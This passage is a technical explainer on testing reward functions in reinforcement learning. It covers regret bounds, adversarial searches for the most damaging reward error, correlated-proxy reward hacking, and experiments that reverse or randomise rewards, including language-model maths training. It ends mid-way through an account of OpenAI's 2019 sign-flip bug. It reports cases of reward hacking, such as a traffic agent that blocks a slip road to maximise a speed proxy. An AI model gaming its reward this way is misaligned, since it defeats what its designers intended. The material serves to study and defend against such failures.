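A completely different policy can earn almost the same return. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu, 2024) gives an example in which the reward is c times the agent's horizontal position, so the agent should go right if c is positive and left if it is negative. Suppose positions run from −10 to 10, and the proxy reward has c = −0.001 while the true reward has c = 0.001. An agent trained on the proxy goes to the left end instead of the right, but loses only 0.02 points per step. The optimal-policy regret is still 1, because the difference between the best and worst possible returns is also 0.02 per step.

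There is a simple limit on the loss in points. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward R, and π̂ the best under the proxy R̂. If the two rewards never differ by more than ‖R − R̂‖∞ on a single step, no policy's discounted returns under them can differ by more than

e = ‖R − R̂‖∞ / (1 − γ)

because the discount weights add up to 1 / (1 − γ). It follows that

J_R(π*) ≤ J_R̂(π*) + e ≤ J_R̂(π̂) + e ≤ J_R(π̂) + 2e

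The first and last steps switch between the two rewards, and each costs at most e. The middle step holds because π̂ is best under the proxy. The true return lost is therefore at most

2‖R − R̂‖∞ / (1 − γ)

Dividing this by the true return range gives a limit on optimal-policy regret. The same limit applies to worst-case regret, because it holds whenever the new policy's proxy return is at least as high as the old policy's. For long-run average reward, the factor 1 / (1 − γ) disappears and the loss is at most 2‖R − R̂‖∞ per step.

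*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the discounted bound to limit the loss when an agent reuses a policy from one task on another. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) adds a term for tasks whose transition probabilities also differ. The added term matters if the tester works in a simulator, because an agent with a perfect reward can still fail if its predictions about where its actions lead are wrong. Ingebrand and colleagues describe a treadmill that an agent can cross only if it is faster than the belt. A tiny error in the belt's speed can determine whether the agent reaches a reward of 10 or gets pushed back.

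The bound can be tightened when the agent can't change how long an episode lasts, since added constants then make no difference and only the spread of the errors matters. In the average-reward case, the loss is at most

max(R̂ − R) − min(R̂ − R)

In the three-state example, the error is x + 1 in the middle state and 0 elsewhere. The error's spread is 2.25 at the threshold, and the actual loss just above the threshold is 2.12. This loss is within 6% of the largest that any error with this spread could cause. With ε = 0.01, it is within 1%.

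### In what sense the error is small

The bound means that no proxy can select a minimising policy in the average-reward setting unless the spread of its errors is at least as large as the return range. By that standard, the error in the example is as large as it needs to be for a total failure. It is small only by other standards:

- It is about 11% of the reward at the goal, or 6% when ε = 0.01.
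- It affects one state, where the optimal policy spends 1/17 of its time. On data collected from that policy, the average error would be only 0.13 points per step.
- It changes the direction of the reward by less than 6°.

A tester should compare the reward error with the range of average returns. Comparing it with the reward at the goal could make it look minor, because that reward is much larger than anything the agent can earn on average. Here the error is 2.25 and the goal reward is 20, but the best and worst policies differ by only 2.12 points per step. Measuring that range requires finding the minimising policy as well as the optimal one.

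This comparison also explains why the jump at x = 1.25 can lose so much true reward. Under a proxy with x = 1.24, switching to the policy that is optimal for x = 1.26 loses less than 0.01 points per step. Under the true reward, the same switch loses the entire range from the best policy to the worst. That loss comes from the 0.02-point change combined with the 2.24-point error that the first proxy already had in the middle state. The first proxy's optimal policy was still correct, so a test that checked only that policy would have missed the error.

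If a designer is confident that no reward is wrong by more than 0.05 points in either direction, the spread is at most 0.1 and the regret is at most 0.05, so no further search is needed. But few people can be that confident about every state, and a larger error isn't necessarily harmful. If the proxy undervalued the goal by 2.25 points instead of overvaluing the middle state, its optimal policy would still be correct. The goal's reward would have to fall by more than 19 points before the optimal policy changed, and even then the agent would stay in the common state, with a regret of 0.53. The size of an error therefore limits the regret, but the actual regret also depends on which state's reward is wrong.

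## How to search for the reward error that does most damage

A tester who tries a few reward errors by hand can easily miss the worst one. A more thorough approach is to start with a set of reward functions that could each plausibly be the true one, and search for the one under which the agent's policy loses the most. The adversary in this test controls the reward function, but not the agent or its environment. The difference between the reward function it finds and the proxy is the most damaging error the set allows.

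### Choosing the set of plausible rewards

The simplest set has a lower and an upper bound on each reward. For example, a designer might be confident that vegetables are worth 3 to 10 points to Alice, pasta 4 to 8, and ice cream 0 to 5. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and comfort for a car, the designer can bound the weights instead, and there are usually far fewer of them.

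Bounds alone can be too loose. If every reward has the same bounds, the set contains each reward function's exact opposite, and no fixed policy can guarantee more than half the return range. The tester can narrow the set with preferences. If Alice says she prefers vegetables to pasta, the tester removes every reward function that values pasta more. Comparing two longer sequences of events also narrows the set, because it requires one sequence's total reward to be at least as large as the other's. Observed behaviour can also supply constraints if the tester assumes a model of how people choose.

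A third option keeps every reward function that has a given correlation with the proxy on familiar behaviour. It needs no bounds on individual rewards, but it has a serious gap, described later in this section.

### Minimax regret

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, measure a policy π by its maximum regret over the set:

max of [ J_R(π′) − J_R(π) ], over every R in the set and every policy π′

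The adversary picks a reward R and a rival policy π′ that gets a higher return under R than the agent's policy does. π′ is the policy the agent should have followed if R were the true reward, and the agent's regret is the difference between the two returns. The minimax-regret policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose Alice's assistant must serve the same dinner every night. If it serves vegetables, the adversary values them at 3 and pasta at 8, and the rival serves pasta, for a regret of 5. If it serves pasta, the adversary values pasta at 4 and vegetables at 10, for a regret of 6. Ice cream has a maximum regret of 10. Vegetables are therefore the minimax-regret choice, and no other dinner can beat them by more than 5 points under any reward in the set. If Alice has said that she prefers vegetables to pasta, vegetables must be worth at least 4, and their maximum regret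 falls to 1.

In a larger problem with bounds, the adversary can easily find the worst reward function for a given rival by setting each reward to its upper bound where the rival spends more time than the agent, and to its lower bound where the rival spends less. It can also easily find the best rival for a given reward function by ordinary planning. Finding both together is hard because the regret depends on the product of the two unknowns. Regan and Boutilier solve this exactly with an integer programme, which is practical only in small problems.

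A tester can instead alternate between the two easy steps. The regret never falls at any step, but the search can stop before it reaches the worst reward, so it gives only a lower limit on the maximum regret. A poor search therefore makes a policy look safer than it is. Regan and Boutilier also tried a faster approximation that drops the integer constraints. Its average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%.

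To find the minimax-regret policy, they start with a short list of rewards and rival policies and compute the policy with the smallest maximum regret on that list. They then run the adversary against this policy, add the pair it finds to the list, and repeat until it finds no pair with higher regret. An engineer who already has a policy only needs to run the adversary.

### Using the worst reward to decide what to ask

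The search also shows which uncertainties matter. In the dinner example, the designer could ask whether vegetables are worth at least 6.5 points. If they are, the maximum regret of serving them falls from 5 to 1.5, and there is no point in asking about ice cream, since it is worth at most 5. If they aren't, pasta becomes the better choice, with a maximum regret of 2.5.

Regan and Boutilier automate this by weighting the gap between each state-action pair's reward bounds by the time that the current policy or its rival spends there, then asking about the pair with the largest weighted gap. They tested the rule on 20 random MDPs, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions brought the maximum regret to zero, which proves that the policy is optimal. The bounds still had 67.8% of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty about the rewards made no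 difference. A rule that always asked about the widest unweighted gap left only 15.6% of the width, but reduced regret more slowly.

In a second test, an agent divided three units of computing resources between two servers whose demand kept changing. This problem had 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the pairs.

Regan and Boutilier warn that people may answer such questions wrongly by confusing a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, and their method doesn't correct for this. In the three-state example, this mistake could exclude the middle state's true reward of −1 from the set, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

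### Worst-case return

Most research on MDPs with uncertain parameters uses a different criterion, the worst-case return. It prefers the policy whose lowest return over the set is highest. Suppose the set contains two rewards and the agent has two policies:

| Policy | Return under first reward | Return under second reward | Lowest return | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
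| B | 60 | 12 | 12 | 40 |

Worst-case return picks B, which gives up 40 points under the first reward to gain 2 under the second. Minimax regret picks A. (If the agent can choose at random, using A in 20 episodes out of 21 lowers the maximum regret slightly further, to 1.9.)

Worst-case return also depends on constants that don't affect behaviour. If a constant added to the second reward raises the returns of both A and B under that reward by 100, the lowest return becomes 100 for A and 60 for B, and the criterion switches from B to A, although the regrets stay the same.

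Regret in points still depends on the scale of each reward, and dividing by the return range works only if the class of policies is wide enough. If A and B are the only policies, each is the worst policy under one of the rewards, so both have a maximum normalised regret of 1. If the class also includes a policy that has a return of 0 under both rewards, A's maximum falls to 2/12, or 0.17, and B's to 40/100, or 0.4.

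Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compare worst-case return and regret for agents that are uncertain about their teammates instead of the reward. They recommend worst-case return when the result must not fall below some level, as with casualties in surgery, and regret when the aim is to avoid doing much worse than was possible. Regret is usually the better choice for testing a reward function, because a low return may only mean that no policy can achieve a high return under that reward. Worst-case return makes sense when all candidate rewards measure the same thing from the same zero point and a low score is harmful in itself.

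### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

A designer often can't give bounds for every state but has checked that the proxy works on ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* formalises this by calling a proxy r-correlated with the true reward if the two have a positive correlation r over the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true return than the reference policy gets.

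In a simulation of cars merging onto a motorway, for example, the proxy rewards high average speed and the true reward penalises long journeys. The two rewards agree well when cars drive as people normally do. An agent that maximises the proxy blocks the slip road, so traffic on the motorway moves freely but the cars waiting on the slip road never arrive.

The paper measured true returns in this environment and four others. Its remedy, ORPO, subtracts from the proxy return a penalty for moving away from the reference policy's occupancy measure.

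| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Reference policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards speed instead of short journeys | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | Counts cost instead of health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | Uses a small reward model in place of a large one | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
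| Watering tomatoes | Gives a bonus for standing in a sprinkler | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

These are medians over five runs, using the penalty strength that gave the best true return. Nobody could choose the strength that way if the true reward were unknown.

The penalty has to depend on which states the agent reaches. In the insulin environment, a penalty on changes to the agent's action probabilities gave a return of −74.8 thousand, slightly worse than the reference policy. Giving a little less insulin at each step hardly changes those probabilities, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

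### The worst reward at a given correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lets the adversary pick any reward whose correlation with the proxy is r, and derives a formula for the result. The paper standardises every reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. It measures return as the discounted average reward per step, so the reference policy's return is 0 under every reward in the set.

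Let d be the policy's occupancy measure and d_ref the reference policy's. The policy's departure from the reference is

χ² = Σ (d − d_ref)² / d_ref

Dividing by d_ref makes rare behaviour count heavily. If the reference policy does something 1% of the time and the new policy does it 10% of the time, that alone adds 0.09² / 0.01 = 0.81.

Liu and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, but a geometric argument gives the same answer:

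1. Let L = d / d_ref. Because every reward averages 0 under the reference policy, the return under R is Σ d_ref (L − 1) R. This is a dot product between the policy's departure, L − 1, and the reward, with d_ref as the weights.
2. With these weights, each reward has length 1 and the departure has length √χ².
3. Let E be the policy's return under the standardised proxy. The angle α between the departure and the proxy satisfies cos α = E / √χ². The angle β between the proxy and the true reward satisfies cos β = r.
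4. The adversary can turn the true reward in any direction that keeps it at angle β from the proxy. The worst direction makes an angle of α + β with the departure, so the return is √χ² cos(α + β).

Expanding the cosine gives the worst-case return:

r·E − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E²)

Suppose r = 0.4. A bold policy with a proxy return of E = 2 and χ² = 20 has a worst-case return of 0.8 − 0.917 × 4, or about 2.87 standard deviations below the reference policy. A mild policy with E = 0.5 and χ² = 0.26 has a worst-case return of 0.2 − 0.917 × 0.1, or about 0.11 above the reference. Only the mild policy is certain to improve on the reference, even though its proxy return is a quarter of the bold policy's.

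The bold policy would instead be the better choice under minimax regret. It earns 4.47 under the most favourable reward in the set, while the mild policy never earns more than 0.29, so choosing the mild policy can reduce return by at least 4.17. Choosing the bold policy can reduce return by at most 3.16 compared with the mild one. Worst-case return is the right criterion here if the reference policy is acceptable and anything worse is not.

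The formula guarantees an improvement whenever E / √χ² is above √(1 − r²), which is 0.917 at r = 0.4. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule is the same kind of test, comparing the proxy gain per unit of change with the sine of an angle. *Correlated Proxies* has an earlier lower bound that becomes positive at the same point. It is looser elsewhere and gives −5.25 for the bold policy and 0.08 for the mild one.

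The worst reward also has a formula. If P is the standardised proxy, it is

R* = r·P − √(1 − r²) · (L − 1 − E·P) / √(χ² − E²)

R* is partly a scaled copy of the proxy. The rest of R* is lowest at state-action pairs that the policy visits much more often than the reference policy did, where the proxy doesn't account for the increase. A tester can list the state-action pairs with the lowest R* and ask someone who knows the task whether they could be that bad.

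### Training against the worst reward

Because the adversary's choice has a formula, an agent can train directly on the worst-case return. Liu and colleagues call this method Max-Min. They compared it with ORPO in the same five environments, with five random seeds in each. The agents received only the proxy reward. The researchers chose correlations of 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin, and 0.4 for both tomatoes and the language model.

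Max-Min had a higher worst-case return than ORPO in all the environments, which is unsurprising because Max-Min trains on worst-case return. Its true and proxy returns were competitive. A more informative test used 1,000 randomly weighted rewards at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic environments. Over a wide range of correlations, Max-Min had the highest average return and the lowest variance. At low correlations, the methods' average returns moved closer together and their variances rose.

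The language model comparison also included averaging five reward models, a common defence against reward hacking. Averaging improved the true return only slightly over the reference policy, and its worst-case return was lower than Max-Min's.

Estimating L is much of the practical difficulty. Liu and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' visits and calculate L from its output. They found that ORPO's original code trained this network too little, so the agent still visited places where the reference policy had rarely or never been. Fully training the network also improved ORPO's worst-case return, but raised training time from about 7 hours to 37 for insulin and from 5 to 10 for traffic.

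### Which features the worst reward exploits

A reward that can take any value at any state may be implausible and hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a linear version, in which the adversary can choose only the weights on a list of known features. In the traffic environment, the proxy gives speed a weight of 1, acceleration 1 and the distance between cars 0.1. If the worst reward put nearly all its weight on distance, an engineer would know to check whether the agent earns its proxy reward by driving too close to the car in front.

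Agents trained against this adversary had the highest worst-case return when the tester scored them on the features the adversary had used. Their advantage shrank when the scoring used the true reward's features, some of which were missing from training. The pandemic proxy, for instance, gives infections a weight of 10, the level of restrictions 0.1 and the smoothness of policy changes 0.01. The true reward adds political cost with a weight of 10, which an adversary that has only the proxy's features can't exploit. The general Max-Min agents lost little when scored on the true reward's features.

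The linear version isn't useful for insulin dosing or the language model, where each reward has only one feature. It can also give the original features negative weights, so the worst reward might, for example, favour longer journeys. This can happen because the method mixes the features to make them uncorrelated, then requires only the weights on the mixed features to be non-negative. A tester can rule this out by constraining the original weights instead and solving the problem numerically.

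### Where the reference policy never goes

The correlation depends only on the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. If the policy never visits a pair, the adversary can assign any penalty there without changing the correlation, so the worst-case return has no lower limit. This is the method's main weakness, because optimising a proxy tends to lead to unfamiliar behaviour. For example, human drivers almost never stop permanently on a slip road, so data on normal driving hardly constrains the penalty for doing so.

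Liu and colleagues work around this in two ways: they either assign a fixed minimum reward to every unvisited pair, or leave those pairs out of the worst-case return and report how much time the policy spends on them. Suppose the mild policy spends 2% of its time on unvisited pairs and the rest of its behaviour contributes 0.11 to its worst-case return. That return is 0.01 with a minimum reward of −5, and −0.89 with a minimum of −50. The minimum should therefore come from knowledge of the task, and a tester should also report the 2%.

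Detecting unvisited pairs is also unreliable when there are too many states to list. The network that estimates L should give an infinite value for these pairs, but it gave no infinite values for any policy in the pandemic and insulin environments. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network may have had too little training or may be unable to recognise rare events.

Combining the correlation with bounds on each reward closes the gap, since the bounds apply everywhere. The formula no longer holds, but a computer can still find the worst reward efficiently if the set also includes rewards that vary less under the reference policy.

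A proxy can correlate very highly with the true reward and still select the worst policy. In the three-state example, this happens with the proxy that gives 1.5 points for the middle state. If the reference policy always moves, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.992, because both give 20 points at the goal, which account for nearly all the variation. The policy that stays in the middle state has χ² = 16 and a standardised proxy return of only 0.05, so its worst-case return is −0.45. Its actual return is also −0.45, because with three states, only two standardised rewards have this correlation with the proxy, and the true reward is the worse of them for this policy.

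A loss of 0.45 standard deviations is the entire return range here. To show how large a loss is, the tester should find the best and worst policies under R* and divide the loss by the range between them. The calculation also assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If it could depend on the action, the adversary could assign any penalty to staying in the middle state, because the reference policy never stays there.

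### Reporting how the result depends on the set

Enlarging the set of possible reward functions can raise the maximum regret but never lower it, so a single figure is hard to interpret without knowing the set that produced it. If bounds define the set, the tester can widen it in steps. Suppose the best guess for Alice's dinners is 10 for vegetables, 8 for pasta and 0 for ice cream, and each value could be wrong by up to k points. Serving vegetables has a maximum regret of 0 until k reaches 1, and 2k − 2 after that. An engineer can then judge whether errors of more than 1 point are likely.

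With correlations, the equivalent is to vary r:

| Correlation r | Bold policy's worst-case return | Mild policy's worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −3.52 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | −2.87 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | −2.00 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | −0.80 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The most useful single number is the correlation above which a policy is certain to beat the reference. When E is positive, this threshold is √(1 − E² / χ²). It is 0.89 for the bold policy and 0.20 for the mild one. In the three-state example it is 0.9999, so a correlation of 0.992 is too low to guarantee that the policy beats the reference.

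For a policy with a positive proxy return, the worst-case return rises with r, so the tester needs only a lower limit on the true correlation. People can estimate this limit by scoring a random sample of the reference policy's steps. If 100 independent steps give a correlation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55. At 0.22, the mild policy's worst-case return is still just above zero. But the scorers might again confuse reward with value, and scoring more steps would not correct the resulting error.

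Liu and colleagues had no such estimate, so they tried correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that produced the best worst-case return. A tester doing the same should score all the resulting policies at the same value of r, since otherwise a policy can score better just because its assumed correlation was higher. The tester should also report the reference policy, because the same two rewards can correlate strongly on one policy's behaviour and weakly on another's.

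The tester should also publish the worst reward. If people who know the task agree that it can't be the true reward, the tester can add a constraint to exclude it and rerun the search. If they think it could be, the designer should find out before training whether it is.

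## Reversing the reward in training to see whether it matters

The calculations so far assume that an agent optimises its reward function well. In practice, an agent's behaviour also depends on its starting policy, its training data and the learning algorithm, and any of these can matter more than the reward. One way to check how much the reward matters is to train the agent again with the sign of the reward reversed. If it still performs well, something other than the reward explains its performance.

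### The experiment

The tester trains four versions of the agent that differ only in their reward:

- The original version gets the reward function as written.
- The reversed version gets the same reward with its sign flipped.
- The random version gets numbers that have nothing to do with what it does.
- The no-reward version gets zero on every step.

Apart from the reward, the training runs should match in everything, including the starting policy, the data, the settings and the number of training steps. The tester repeats all four runs with several random seeds and scores every agent under the true reward. Scoring agents under the reward they trained on would be misleading, because an agent trained on −R can get a high return under −R by failing at the task.

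The reward's influence is the true return of the original version minus that of the reversed version, and its benefit is the true return of the original version minus that of the no-reward version. A reward can have a large influence and no benefit if reversing it greatly lowers the true return but removing it doesn't.

Random rewards between 0 and 1 can create a hidden incentive for longer episodes because they average 0.5 per step. Random rewards that average zero avoid this. The reversed reward can have the same problem, along with the other technical faults of training on −R.

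### How to read the results

| Original | No reward | Reversed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | Low | The reward drives behaviour and helps |
| Medium | Medium | Low | The reward drives behaviour but doesn't help |
| High | High | High | Something else produces the good behaviour |
| Low | Medium | Medium or high | The reward is harmful, or its sign is wrong |
| Low | Low | Low | Training failed, or the reward never reached the agent |

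The random version should score about the same as the no-reward version. If it doesn't, the learning algorithm is changing the agent's behaviour even though the reward carries no information.

An agent trained on the reversed reward may still perform well for two reasons. Training may have failed to follow the reward, since a perfect optimiser given the negated true reward would find the return-minimising policy. Or training may have followed the reward, but all the policies the agent could learn perform well, so their returns span a narrow range. If the tester can find a worse policy that the agent could have learned, for example by writing one by hand, then the optimiser missed it and the first explanation is right.

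The three-state example shows how training on a reversed proxy can lead to a higher true return than training on the original. When the proxy gives 1.5 points for the middle state, its optimal policy stays there and has a normalised true return of 0. The reversed proxy gives −1.5 in the middle state and −20 at the goal, so its optimal policy stays in the common state and has a normalised true return of 0.47.

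### A reward with strong influence and no benefit

Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *LocusRL*, ran a version of this experiment on the board game Connect Four. Every agent received a terminal reward, which depends on the result of the game. Some also received a dense reward, which used a set of rules to score individual moves, and others received the dense reward with its sign reversed. The researchers trained three seeds of each version and counted wins in 60 games per seed:

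| Seed | Terminal reward only | With dense reward | With reversed dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38 | 30 | 1 |
| Second | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| Third | 38 | 27 | 3 |
| Win rate | 57.2% | 46.7% | 2.8% |

The dense reward had an influence of 44 percentage points and a benefit of −11 points. A tester who trained only the last two versions would have seen win rates of 46.7% and 2.8% and might have concluded that the dense reward was teaching the agent to win.

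The evidence that the dense reward influenced training is strong despite the small number of seeds, because no agent trained on the reversed reward won more than 3 of 60 games. The evidence that the dense reward did harm is much weaker, because it lowered the number of wins in two seeds and made no difference in the third. It may have failed to help because the rules scored some moves wrongly. Luan and colleagues later found errors in their original tactical reference and don't assume that the rules were perfect.

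They also took these measurements at training step 100, so the reversed reward may only have slowed learning. If a dense reward is pure potential shaping, its reverse is potential shaping too, with −Φ in place of Φ. Neither changes the optimal policy, but the reversed one can steer an agent away from good moves for a long time. Longer runs would show whether the agents recover.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

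Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings, without letting it try actions itself. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) replaced the rewards in such recordings with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. One task was Hopper, in which a simulated robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling over.

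Agents trained on the wrong rewards often moved much better than the policies that had produced the recordings, and better than agents trained to imitate those recordings. They sometimes outperformed agents trained on the true reward. The same effect appeared with five algorithms on dozens of datasets.

Their explanation has two parts, the first of which is pessimism. An offline algorithm can't test what happens outside its data, so it typically treats unfamiliar situations as bad. Suppose the true reward on each step is between 0 and 1, and staying upright earns 0.6 on average. With the sign reversed and γ = 0.99, staying upright forever has a return of −60. If the recordings stop when the robot falls, a pessimistic algorithm may assign the worst possible reward, −1, to every step after that, for a total of −100. The robot therefore stays upright, even though every upright step lowers its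 return.

The second part is data coverage. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem, where R̂ is the reward in the data:

maximise Σ d(s, a) R̂(s, a)

subject to d(s, a) = 0 for every state-action pair that never appears in the data

The constraint keeps the agent within familiar behaviour for the whole episode, which Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. Whether the agent performs well then depends on the recordings. People often stop recording when a robot fails, or collect data only from competent operators, so the policies that stay within the data may all be fairly good. In the extreme case where the data come from an optimal policy, the agent can stay within the data only by acting optimally, whatever reward it is trained on.

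When all the policies that stay within the data are good, their returns fall within a narrow range. In a small environment, a tester can check this by restricting the linear programme for the return-minimising policy to policies that stay within the data.

The random rewards are weaker evidence than the reversed ones. Li and colleagues write that none of the wrong rewards encouraged the robot to stay alive, but the random rewards averaged 0.5 per step, which may have favoured longer episodes.

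The protection disappears if the recordings change. More varied data can improve the best policy an agent can learn from the true reward, but it also includes more ways to behave badly, so the agent becomes more sensitive to errors in the reward. If the recordings mostly show bad behaviour, the agent may do badly even with the correct reward. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine check of offline algorithms, because a high benchmark score may come mainly from the data.

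### Random rewards and mathematics scores

Developers often train language models on mathematics by giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for any other. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced this with rewards that carry little or no information about correctness. It used the GRPO algorithm, which samples a group of answers to each question, in this case 16. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all 16 rewards are equal, the model does not change, so the no-reward version is the starting model.

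The researchers mainly studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, ran similar tests with a different algorithm on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the change in percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
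|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 | +30.2 | +6.1 |
| Incorrect answers | +24.1 | +16.2 | −6.1 |
| Random | +21.4 | +16.7 | −5.7 |
| Correct format only | +13.8 | +14.5 | −1.0 |
| Starting score | 49.4% | 40.8% | 32.5% |

Shao and colleagues also tested OLMo2, a family of models with public training data. Its scores stayed roughly flat with the uninformative rewards and rose substantially only when training rewarded correct answers.

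The difference between the correct and random rows shows how much the information in the reward contributed. It is 7.7 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 13.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 11.8 for Llama. The information in the reward therefore contributed more to Llama's score than to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's, even though Qwen2.5-Math-7B's total gain from training on correct answers was nearly five times as large.

To reward incorrect answers, Shao and colleagues chose questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded only that answer. Many of these answers were close to the correct one, so the reasoning behind them may have been mostly sound. The model also had to produce a readable answer to be rewarded. An exact reversal of the reward would give 1 to every wrong answer, including gibberish, and would be a harder test.

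### How a random reward can change a model

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. The answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Starting each answer with a sentence saying that the model would use Python raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the scores of the Llama and OLMo2 models, which used code badly or not at all.

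Random rewards should favour every kind of answer equally, so Shao and colleagues looked for a bias in the algorithm. GRPO uses clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move the probability of a token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. Once the probability has risen or fallen by more than 20%, pushes further in that direction no longer count, but pushes back still do. With random rewards, the pushes cancel out on average within these limits, but outside them they pull the probability back.

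The clipping limits affect common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can raise the token's probability but never lower it. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, which it can easily exceed. Common habits therefore tend to become more common, which raises the score if the habit is useful, as writing code was for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

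Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in three ways, and random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. However, two of these ways also cut the number of updates by a factor of eight, and some runs using the third still improved. The 2025 version of the paper presents clipping as a hypothesis, while the abstract of the 2026 revision presents it as the explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, describes a rival view that the bias is too small to matter and that strong models from any family can gain. The review leaves the question open.

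### Whether the models had already seen the test

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the Qwen models had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to *Checking the Checkers*. On a new benchmark that the models couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. On this view, training on random rewards mostly helps the model recall answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this by looking for the layers of the Qwen network where the switch to recall happens.

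Wu and colleagues disagree that contamination is the main cause. They used puzzles about newly defined mathematical operations, and neither model could reproduce any question exactly from a partial prompt. Random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 27.2% to 53.6%, and Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Correct rewards raised the scores to 82.4% and 76.0%.

They propose that random rewards help when a model can already do the task but does it inconsistently. They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. On most tasks where pass@k was low, random and incorrect rewards didn't help and often did harm, while correct rewards still worked.

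The puzzles are good evidence that random rewards can raise scores without word-for-word memorisation, though the models may still have trained on similar puzzles. The results on counterfactual questions, which Wu and colleagues also count as familiar and uncontaminated, fit their theory less well. Random rewards added 13.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.8 for Llama, and incorrect rewards lowered both models' scores.

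More recently, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 on random strings of tokens in place of questions, and a coin toss decided each reward. When an instruction to solve the maths problem accompanied the random strings, accuracy on separate test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the results were very different. The training contained no real questions and no information about correctness, so the model must already have had the ability. The result also shows that gains from random rewards aren't limited to Qwen.

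### Rewards given in context

Some language-model agents improve without any change to their weights. The developer puts earlier attempts and their scores into the prompt, and the model tries again. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the scores matter by flipping them, replacing them with random values or leaving them out, on two sets of programming problems and a text-based science game.

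Agents that saw earlier attempts with their true scores did clearly better than agents that saw no earlier attempts. Randomising or removing the scores made almost no difference to this improvement. Flipping them, so that the best attempts were labelled the worst, reduced it slightly on the programming problems. Most of the improvement came from the attempts themselves, and even shuffled or corrupted attempts worked about as well as real ones, as long as they were relevant to the task.

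The scores do affect the model's output. Showing the model earlier programs, even without scores, raised the share of new programs that matched one of them from 16.3% to 34.3%. Adding true scores made the model copy the best program more often and the worst one less often, but this effect was only about 14% as large as the effect of showing it a program at all.

In a further test, each version of the prompt contained the same attempts and only the scores differed. Across six models and 360 model-problem pairs, true scores beat flipped scores, random scores and no memory in only 14 pairs. In another 133, true scores improved on no memory but didn't beat both flipped and random scores. These counts probably overstate how little the scores matter, because Kwon and colleagues count a tie as evidence that they don't. If the scores had no effect and there were no ties, true scores would still come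 first by chance in at least a third of the 147 improved pairs, or 49. The much lower figure of 14 suggests that ties were common, perhaps because many problems were too easy or too hard to reveal a difference.

*TR-ICRL* (2026) found a larger effect in a method that prompts Qwen2.5-7B to rethink its answers after seeing a reward. Accuracy was lower with wrong rewards than with the method's usual ones, but still higher than without the method. One explanation in the paper is that on hard questions, where the model is nearly always wrong, even an uninformative reward often correctly marks the answer as wrong, which leads the model to try something else.

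### The sign error of 2019

OpenAI once ran a reversed version by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training a language model to continue stories in a positive and happy tone, using a reward learned from people's ratings. The training objective was

r − β KL

where r is the learned reward, KL measures how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model, and β sets the strength of this penalty. During one overnight run, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward.

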